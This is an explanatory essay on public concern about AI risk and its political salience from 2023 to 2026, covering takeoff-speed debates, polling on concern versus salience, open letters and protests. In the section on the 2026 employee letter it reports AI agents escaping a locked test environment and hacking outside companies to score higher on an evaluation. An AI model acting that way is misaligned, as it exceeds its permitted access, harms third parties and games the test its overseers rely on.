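# Public concern about AI risk and its political salience, 2023 to 2026

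## What gradual-takeoff strategists expected the public to do

Public concern about AI risk is the worry about harm from artificial intelligence that people report, mostly to pollsters. Its political salience is how much that worry matters to people compared with their other concerns, especially when they vote. Since 2023, when an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems drew wide press attention, large numbers of Americans have told pollsters that they are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it. But AI ranked low among voters' priorities until well into 2026, then rose quickly in the months before the November midterm elections, largely through opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run.

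AI strategists, the loose group of researchers, bloggers and company executives who write about how the world might survive the arrival of very powerful AI, disagreed about how the public would respond to gradual progress. Some hoped that if AI advanced gradually, ordinary people would see the danger coming and press governments to act in time. Others thought this was wishful thinking. They argued mostly between 2017 and 2023, in blog posts, interviews and one company statement, when there was little public opinion about AI to check their views against. Their writing was often more guarded than this summary suggests, and several of them were not writing about voters at all.

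### What makes a takeoff gradual

Takeoff is the period when AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. A fast takeoff leaves society little time to react. In a gradual takeoff, which older texts usually call slow, capabilities grow over years, and visible, disruptive systems arrive before the most dangerous ones.

The best-known image of a fast takeoff is "a brain in a box in a basement", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used in a 2011 debate. In this scenario, a small team has a few deep insights and builds a program clever enough to rewrite itself, and an intelligence explosion follows within weeks or hours. People outside the team see no reason to worry until it is over. Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes the passage in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* and argues that a society would be unlikely to rush to regulate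 something that looked like an academic hobby until just before the end.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), an essay published on 24 February 2018, is the standard statement of the rival case. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at the AI company OpenAI, starts from the common observation in engineering that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself. He argues that somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that is generally as capable as people or more so) before anybody builds AGI, and that this version would already transform the economy and the balance of military force. One part of the essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano later went through passage by passage, has the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Progress is faster in the sense that the world starts changing sooner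 if strong systems are in use before the strongest one exists.

Christiano also proposed a test for gradual takeoff: world output must double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the test, and in *Arguments about fast takeoff* Christiano says he expects this to happen. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in some 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year takes 100%. On a path that passes the test, people live through four years of growth at roughly six times the ordinary rate before anything faster begins. On a path that fails it, output might grow by 13% over four ordinary years and then double in the fifth. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) before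 a two-year one (about 41%). He still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Economic output is only a rough guide to what the public notices, though. If firms are slow to adopt AI, its abilities can climb steadily while the economic statistics barely move and most people see little. A gradual takeoff can also be fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* puts about a 10% chance on a takeoff of less than three months, 25% on less than a year, 50% on less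 than three years and 80% on less than ten. When he measures from an earlier point, when AI could do 20% of AI research, the chance of less than three years falls to about 30%.

Even if people who reject the basement story are right, the public may get no more than a few years of warning, which is a short time in politics. In 2022, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the online forum of a movement that has put much money and effort into AI safety, wrote that activists normally allow six to ten years to pass a significant law or reform, with many failures on the way. The commenter's example was an eight-year, $100 million campaign for the law that let Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, negotiate drug prices.

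### The expected reaction, link by link

The hope that gradual AI will lead to timely rules is a chain with four links:

1. People see AI's power, and some of its harms, well before it can cause a catastrophe.
2. They become worried.
3. The worry becomes political demand, so that politicians gain by acting on AI and lose by ignoring it.
4. Governments act in time.

Barnett came closest to forecasting the whole sequence. Most of the others predicted one or two steps and either doubted the rest or did not discuss them.

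The most widely supported expectation was that people would see the danger early. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (June 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier regretted signing a group statement on AI risk and wrote that he thought "we'll see any new security risks coming long before they get here". He borrowed the reasoning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that the belligerent machines would come only after the grumpy ones, the annoying ones and the arrogant ones. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, told the research group AI Impacts in August 2019 that gradual progress makes AI systems likely to fail in ways that don't cause extinction before they fail in ways that do.

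OpenAI had a commercial interest in the same idea, since it showed AI to the public by releasing it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, the company said it wanted to deploy successively stronger systems because a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", to feel the benefits and drawbacks themselves, and "to put regulation in place". OpenAI did not say that people would use the time, though it did say that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, that governments should be able to see into the largest training runs, and that the public should have a say in major decisions. It also expected the transition, even if it began slowly, "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages", which would leave the public less time to respond as the stakes rose.

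According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI later described its 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, as excessive caution that came from picturing AGI as a single sudden event. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this, saying the staged release of GPT-2 had already followed the gradual philosophy.

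Releasing a system does not guarantee that people grasp what it can do. Yudkowsky made a strong version of this objection in 2017, arguing that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI, meaning that no event will make it common knowledge that the time to act has come and that nobody will look foolish for acting. He wrote that leading scientists had published their own criteria for believing AGI was near. According to his list, which Barnett reproduces, they would believe it once they could see how to build it with the tools they had, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once an AI impressed them in ways that still felt magical. Yudkowsky thought AGI would be more or less built by the time any of that was true. In a milder form of the problem, people who use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as finding recipes, see only gradual improvement in those tasks. There is better evidence for this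 form, and OpenAI's later statement *AI progress and recommendations* calls the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense".

The early optimists said little about whether people would worry. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports Christiano's view that there was not yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so the fact that people were not worried did not mean they would stay unworried as human-level AI came closer. This is not a prediction of alarm, and it is unclear whether the people in question are voters or AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which records the interview of 13 August 2019 behind that report, he is more hopeful than MIRI's researchers about the social consequences of advanced AI, partly because he sees several "saving throws", a gamer's term for late chances to escape a bad outcome.

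Shah was more definite, and he was plainly talking about researchers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even with no extra effort from the people who specialize in preventing that. His main reason was that AI researchers would fix safety problems as they appeared, whereas a pessimist would expect them to patch the symptom and release the system again. As a precedent, he cited the great deal of work on fairness that followed when researchers found that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly. Nobody stopped deploying the systems, and Shah thought society was right not to stop. The precedent supports the claim that a profession notices visible failures, but those failures did not slow deployment.

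Shah drew the same lesson from all four of the conversations AI Impacts held with optimists, his own included. In his *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, machine-learning researchers are the people who will respond to better evidence. The optimism of 2019 therefore offers almost no support for the link between worry and political demand, because it did not depend on politics.

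Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, discussed the public in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022). People worried about extinction had dismissed slowing AI down, partly because they thought the public could never follow the argument. Grace replied that she had talked about AI risk with Uber drivers, her therapist and a makeup artist, and had never found it hard. She suspected, though she was "pretty non-confident", that most people would already grant that AI was dangerous but did not rank it as the world's "most pressing problem". This is the earliest remark in these texts on the gap between concern and salience, and it matches the polls of the next three years fairly well.

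Grace had two ideas about how the gap might close or stop mattering. Opinion can change quickly when a lot of evidence arrives at once, as it did with the coronavirus in February 2020. Disapproval also works through many channels besides national law, such as the jobs people take and what laboratories and local authorities allow, so it can restrain a technology without a central decision. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, doubted that any of this would lead to regulation, because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace replied with a list of valuable technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food. In her post she argued for considering whether to slow AI down, but she did not forecast that the public would demand it.

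A smaller exchange the same year was about whether public worry would last long enough to become political demand. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, sketched a future in which an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and the news fades as it would after an oil spill or a crypto scam. Stefan Schubert commented that he thought people would react far more strongly. He argued that an oil spill does not make people expect a rapid run of worse ones, but harm from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would. They disagreed about how quickly salience decays after a shock. Neither had data on this, but pollsters can measure it.

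### Soares and Barnett on whether governments respond

Strategists used the term "warning shot" for a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could alert the public or governments to a larger danger. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, did not believe that governments would act well even after a warning shot. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (6 October 2022), he based this view on the Covid-19 pandemic.

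He had been telling people since early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible. A pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The research had little economic interest behind it, by his account half a dozen scientists who found it exciting, and governments often paid for it. He argued that if the world could not agree to ban it even then, it would not agree to restrain AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the case for expecting disaster is more abstract. Despite "valiant effort", he wrote, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". In his view, anyone who thinks that governments must help, and will come to their senses after a warning shot, should explain why reasonable voices will be so much louder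 in 2041 than they were in 2021.

Replies disputed the comparison on several grounds. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing under Soares's post on the forum LessWrong, said that a government can be competent at a hard task and fail at an easier one, and that the pandemic was a single case. He therefore had perhaps a 10% hope, with a question mark, of sane government behavior on AI. Others on the two forums named successes, such as the repair of computer systems before the year 2000, the US program to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War, the tracking of asteroids and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, which helps to explain the bans on chemical weapons and cloning and suggests that AI would be harder to ban. One of Soares's defenders answered that AGI is a harder problem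 than anything on the list, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has.

The pandemic case is also flawed as evidence about the public's role, because Soares was testing whether a small group of advisers could make governments sensible, not whether voters would make them act. A commenter under his post described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness fell out of the Biden administration's main spending bill, and blamed the lack of effort to build grassroots support. Covid-19 dominated American life, but preparation for the next pandemic had hardly any constituency. If the commenter was right, the episode is evidence that public worry does not always become public demand, and it leaves open how governments respond when the demand exists. The US government has since taken some action. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump's executive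 order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* directed a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work, though this is well short of a global ban.

Shah and another safety researcher, who posts as evhub, objected that Soares had the wrong audience in mind, because they had always expected warning shots to move the AI companies. The forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, roughly estimated a 75% chance that at least one warning shot occurs, 50% that the people working on AI safety have a good plan ready, 35% that they have the influence to get it carried out, and 5% that the plan then turns a doomed future into a good one. The product is 0.66%, which Lifland thought "pretty high" for a single approach to a problem of that size. In his estimate, the influence belongs to safety specialists, and the public's only role is to become more receptive after a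 frightening event.

Barnett took the opposite side a year later, in an essay posted on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. He thought the events of that year refuted what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He cited the order, the British government's AI safety summit, congressional hearings, heavy press coverage, the pause letter and the scientists' statement on extinction. He noted that all of this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects, and the timing suggested that impressive language models had prompted it more than any campaign had.

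Barnett thought that "by far the most likely scenario" was broad safety regulation that grew stricter as systems grew more capable, "coinciding with popular, growing fears about losing control of the technology". He gave a probability of 60% to 90% that the United States would adopt, before 2035, rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as testing them in simulated settings or examining their internal workings. He reasoned that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that capabilities would rise noticeably over years, leaving time to demonstrate failures, and that people naturally don't want AI to kill everyone. In the comments, he stressed that he was predicting where policy would go as AI took up more of people's lives, not calling existing policy sufficient.

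Much of Barnett's 2023 evidence concerned governments, experts and journalists, whose attention can lapse if voters don't hold them to it. Biden's order, the most concrete item on the list, lasted until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Barnett also wrote that regulation would coincide with popular fear, not that fear would cause it. He expected strong rules with or without campaigning, and advised against broad public advocacy because he feared hasty and badly designed ones. His example was the US copyright act of 1998, which Congress passed with wide support and which, by some accounts, discouraged encryption research around the world.

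The two men contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Barnett predicted that governments would pass substantial rules, and Soares predicted that they would fail at the difficult coordination AI requires. A world with many AI laws, none of them adequate, would fit both posts. Barnett concedes that vigorous regulation might barely reduce the risk of extinction if advanced AI turns out to be extraordinarily difficult to control. They disagree mostly about how difficult that will be. If ordinary regulation, corrected as evidence comes in, is enough, the pandemic is a poor guide, since governments regularly regulate dangerous technologies. If survival depends on stopping profitable work across the whole world, the failure to stop unprofitable work on pathogens is a serious warning. Polls cannot settle that disagreement, but they can show whether the popular fears Barnett forecast appeared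 and whether anyone in office had reason to care.

### Concern, policy support and salience

Three kinds of public opinion are confused in this argument. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI in surveys. Policy support is the share of people who favor a given rule or restriction when an interviewer describes it. Salience is how much weight people give an issue unprompted, against other issues, and when they vote. The claim that worry leads to political demand is about salience, so high levels of concern and policy support do not establish it.

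Gun background checks are the standard American example of a policy with broad but weak support. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls over the following months, around nine in ten Americans favored background checks on all gun sales, but only about one in twenty told Gallup pollsters that guns were the country's most important problem. In April 2013 a proposal to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales won 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. The minority who opposed the checks cared a great deal, belonged to organizations that told them how their senators had voted, and were ready to punish a senator for a wrong vote, which most supporters were not ready to do.

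Support for background checks was lower at the ballot box than in polls. In November 2016, Maine's voters rejected a background-check measure by about 52% to 48%, and Nevada's approved one with just over 50%. Poll respondents can easily agree with a rule described in one sentence, whereas a referendum follows months of advertising about the rule's drawbacks and attracts people who feel strongly. Salience is only part of the explanation, since the Senate's 60-vote requirement and its equal weight for small rural states also matter. Public demand did eventually help produce a law with tighter checks on buyers under 21, which Congress passed in 2022 after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. By then, nine years had passed, with a series of events that strategists would have to call warning shots.

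Salience is harder to measure than concern. The oldest method is an open-ended question that respondents answer in their own words. The best-known example is Gallup's "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The alternative is an issue battery, in which respondents rate the importance of each issue on a list. They can easily rate everything as important, because rating AI highly doesn't stop them from rating health care highly too. Respondents have to choose when they answer the open-ended question, so researchers long treated the answers as a direct measure of importance.

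The political scientist Christopher Wlezien objected to that habit in a 2005 article in *Electoral Studies* subtitled "The problem with 'most important problem'". He argued that the question mixes how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Someone may care enormously about national defense but name it only when a war is going badly, and fewer people mention the economy in a boom even though it still matters to them. A rise in mentions can therefore mean that people care more about an issue, or that they care as much as before but think things have got worse.

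In a rough model that is not Wlezien's own, each person scores every issue from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for how badly it is going, and names the issue with the highest product of the two scores. A voter who gives health care 9 and 6 and AI 9 and 3 will name health care, by 54 to 27. If her second score for AI rises to 7, she will name AI, by 63 to 54, even though her importance score for it hasn't changed. AI can also drop out of people's answers because inflation has jumped, with no change in anyone's view of AI.

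This limits what a low ranking can show. When few people name AI, the rest may think it is trivial, or they may think it is very important but not yet a problem. Someone who accepted the strategists' account of gradual takeoff might well have held the second view in 2023. A sharp rise likewise doesn't show whether people have come to think that AI matters more or that it is going worse. This ambiguity matters less for judging whether politicians feel pressure, because voters who think an issue is both important and going badly are the ones likely to demand action.

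### Which danger people have in mind

The strategists were writing about catastrophic AI risk: loss of human control over AI, its misuse for mass killing, or human extinction. Most people encounter AI through everyday harms such as lost jobs, higher power bills, deepfakes, scams and damage to children. Their worries about these harms are often well founded but distinct from fear of catastrophe. Survey questions about whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, or whether the government should regulate it more, capture both kinds of worry. For the strategists' chain to hold as they described it, people have to fear catastrophe, or at least want rules that would also limit catastrophic risks.

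After the pause letter of March 2023, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a budding conflict between specialists most concerned about AI's existing social effects and those most concerned about what more powerful systems might do. The conflict was based on identity as much as on argument. Members of the public have no such camps to defend, and one person can easily hold both fears. But the two fears call for different laws, such as a ban on fake intimate images for existing harms and a rule for testing the largest models for systems that might escape their operators' control, and neither law would address the other fear.

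Whether the mismatch matters depends on what one wants from the public. Grace thought it hardly mattered. She argued that the public did not have to understand genetic engineering in detail for its dislike to hold the technology back, and that clumsy opposition to things related to AI would probably slow AI as well. Lifland similarly thought that warning shots could open the way to drastic measures without closely resembling the dangers that safety specialists feared most. Barnett's case for careful, expert-led policy rests on the opposite judgment, that rules aimed at the wrong risk impose large costs and add little safety. On Grace's reasoning, a town that blocks a data center because of its electricity bills has helped a little to slow AI. Its vote is still not evidence that anyone there fears losing control of AI.

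## Open letters, expert statements and protests

Open letters were the first organized expression of alarm about advanced AI, and they are the easiest to count. Most people who signed the early ones were researchers, executives, public figures or supporters of the groups that wrote them, so a long list of names shows how far alarm had spread in those circles but is poor evidence of what voters thought. Marches are a closer measure of public pressure, because anyone can join one and it takes a day. The biggest AI marches in London and San Francisco drew a few hundred people.

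### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market, eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make their systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

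The Future of Life Institute's open letter demanded less than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published after the letter on 31 March, explained that the institute was not asking for a halt to all AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on sale. The letter's reasons for a pause were much broader and included the prospect of machines spreading propaganda, automating fulfilling jobs, outnumbering and replacing people, or taking control of civilization. Someone worried only about jobs could sign it as easily as someone worried about extinction, so the signatures do not show which danger the signatories had in mind.

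By 29 March 2023, more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). Mila announced that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world, had signed (*Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). In August 2026 the total was 31,810. Anyone could add a name through the website, and in the first days the list included the names of people who had not signed, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

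Critics attacked the letter from opposite sides. Its first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, and within days the four of them published a reply rejecting the letter. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that exaggerated what the products could do and drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. The two objections reflect incompatible views of the technology, but both imply that the signature count understates how many experts were worried about AI, since some of the most worried refused to sign.

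The laboratories did not pause. Google announced on 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the date on the letter, that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but he also said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and OpenAI kept extending GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. No government imposed a moratorium, though several held hearings or summits that year. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) said that Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause.

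### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. The signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They name no policy, deadline or company.

The extinction statement was short enough to avoid most of the objections that had kept people from signing the pause letter. Signatories did not have to believe that six months was the right length, that GPT-4 was the right threshold or that a pause was possible. The statement also listed no milder harms, so everyone who signed it endorsed the claim about extinction. In the announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the organizers wrote that they hoped to bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of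 opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. The Center for AI Safety verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The most important signatures were those of three laboratory heads, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Until then, a skeptical politician could say that people who talked about extinction did not understand the technology, but that was hard to say of men whose companies were building it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but none from Meta did.

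The executives' signatures also raised suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Warning that AI could cause extinction implies that the companies' products are powerful, and established companies can gain from rules that keep out smaller rivals. These motives explain the executives' signatures better than those of Hinton, who had left Google weeks earlier so that he could speak freely, or of the many professors with nothing to sell. It is also hard to see why Meta would not have signed if the statement was marketing. Still, the executives' signatures are limited evidence of concern, because signing did not commit them to change their own conduct, and their laboratories went on training larger models.

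Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that people deserved to know what the stakes were. In the press release, he cited Covid-19 as a disease threat few people had thought about beforehand and argued that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. The year before, Nate Soares had concluded from the same pandemic that governments do not act even after a disaster.

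### A ban, and then a brake

The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms the best human minds until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In 2023 the institute had objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders, but it had not made public consent a condition for going ahead.

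Besides Hinton and Bengio, the organizers recruited people from outside the field, including Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatures at launch, from scientists, politicians and celebrities. By that evening, after signing had opened to the public, the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000, and the institute's own page showed 134,015 in August 2026, about four times the total for the pause letter. Some of these signatures may have passed lighter checks, because plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, noticed that people could also sign through Eko, a petition site, and that those signatures seemed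 to go into the same total.

A petition with 134,000 signatures is large for such an abstract subject, but the signers were people around the world whom campaigners managed to reach. No chief executive of a leading AI laboratory signed it.

Nine months later, laboratory employees published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The employees warn that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

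A statement asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures from AI staff on its launch day, 28 July (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The list is much shorter than the Future of Life Institute's, but it is better evidence of what insiders think, because only employees of a few companies could sign and many of them were expressing concern about their own work.

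The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the wording because it separates preparing to slow down from actually doing so, avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown", and leaves the worst dangers unstated, so that people who disagree about all of these could still sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found plenty of disagreement in the personal comments on the letter's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

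OpenAI replied that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Anthropic welcomed "broad agreement" on the need for such tools, and Meta declined to comment. OpenAI had paused some of its training, but Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

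Laboratory leaders signed the two texts that did not ask anyone to stop, the one-sentence statement of 2023 and the letter of 2026. They did not sign the 2025 call for a ban, and none of the three largest laboratories' chief executives signed the pause letter. The most likely reason is the one the employees gave, that each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Insiders therefore broadly agreed by 2023 that AI is dangerous, and more broadly by 2026, but they had not agreed on a demand that would require them to give something up.

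### Marches and walkouts

PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, held protests in support of the pause letter's demand. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that only the two organizers attended its British branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. StopAI, a separate group in the San Francisco Bay Area, preferred civil disobedience, and police arrested several of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That tactic produces court cases and headlines with very few people, so turnout is a poor measure of its impact.

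A third group, Stop the AI Race, grew out of a 2025 hunger strike outside DeepMind's office by its organizer, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026), the group's only demand is that the head of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. This condition addresses the companies' main excuse for not pausing. When a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause in January 2026, he said "I think so."

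Attendance figures for the protests are uncertain. For Trazzi's march on 11 July 2026, Financial Express reported a crowd of about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, a report for the local site Mission Local, wrote only of hundreds. The same group rallied on 17 September outside a software conference with some 43,000 visitors. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters, while Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported "dozens".

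The autumn's largest effort was a national walkout on 20 October to "freeze" AI development until the public has a say in it. It was held by Irreplaceable, a coalition that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had launched in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) describes protests in New York and San Francisco a month later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In London, Pause AI UK held its second large march of the year, which Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covered.

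| Date | Protest | Attendance | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause AI UK, outside Google DeepMind, London | 2 | The group's director, in Foot |
| February 2026 | March past OpenAI, Google and Meta, London | More than 300 | Yeni Şafak |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | The organizer, in Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Over 200, or about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle, in Hindustan Times; Financial Express |
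| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | National walkout, rally at OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| November 2026 | Pause AI UK, London | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's stock listing | About 30 in New York, some 90 in San Francisco | El Badil |

The two large San Francisco protests came before the small ones, but the drop in turnout may only reflect the day of the week. The July march was on a Saturday, and the protests with two dozen people were on a Thursday and a Tuesday. London protests grew from two people to several hundred in three years. These crowds are still tiny compared with those of movements that have changed policy. A demonstration in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982, part of the American campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons, drew about a million people by the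 usual estimate.

Far more people reportedly signed up online than attended protests. Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands had joined Pause AI UK's campaign within days. The San Francisco rally that same week drew two dozen people, and the London march two months later drew hundreds. If the sign-up figure is right, interest had grown greatly, but few of the newcomers who gave an email address were yet willing to spend an afternoon at a protest.

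The protests also bring together people with fears that the organizers keep apart. At the London march in November, the protesters who spoke to reporters talked about extinction. At the walkout outside OpenAI, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes students and organizers on the climate, jobs for programmers and data centers in Colorado. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* describes concerns on campus that were mainly about surveillance and software that rejects job applicants. Yet the walkout's official demands included safeguards against catastrophic risks, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch. Katja Grace had expected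 this kind of alliance when she argued that the public's dislike of AI could slow it even if people didn't agree on why it was dangerous. The drawback is that nobody can say how many of the people who walked out cared about losing control of AI.

### Did the letters change public opinion?

The letters received news coverage. The Future of Life Institute, which promoted the superintelligence statement, listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post. The list does not show how many people noticed the story, remembered it a month later or changed their minds.

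The effect of the 2023 letters on public opinion is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which prompted them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a Pew Research Center survey of 13 to 19 March 2023, which ended three days before the date on the pause letter, 58% of American adults had already heard of it and 14% had tried it. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in Pew's December 2022 survey to 52% in August 2023. Most of ChatGPT's spread, the release of GPT-4, both letters, Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's testimony to the Senate all happened between those two surveys, so the surveys alone cannot show how much each contributed to the rise.

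Even weekly polls would not separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT, which made people uneasy directly and also prompted researchers to write letters and editors to put them on the front page. Worry and coverage would have risen together whether or not the letters changed anyone's mind. An experiment can avoid this problem by showing the extinction statement to a random half of a survey sample and comparing the two halves' answers. But it would measure the effect of reading the statement, and most people in 2023 saw at most a headline.

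The letters and statements more plausibly affected what people feared. Using a chatbot may be enough to make someone worry about cheating, wrong answers or losing a job. A chatbot's mistakes don't bring human extinction to mind, so most people who came to fear it must have got the idea from films, books or experts, and in 2023 experts were suddenly on the news.

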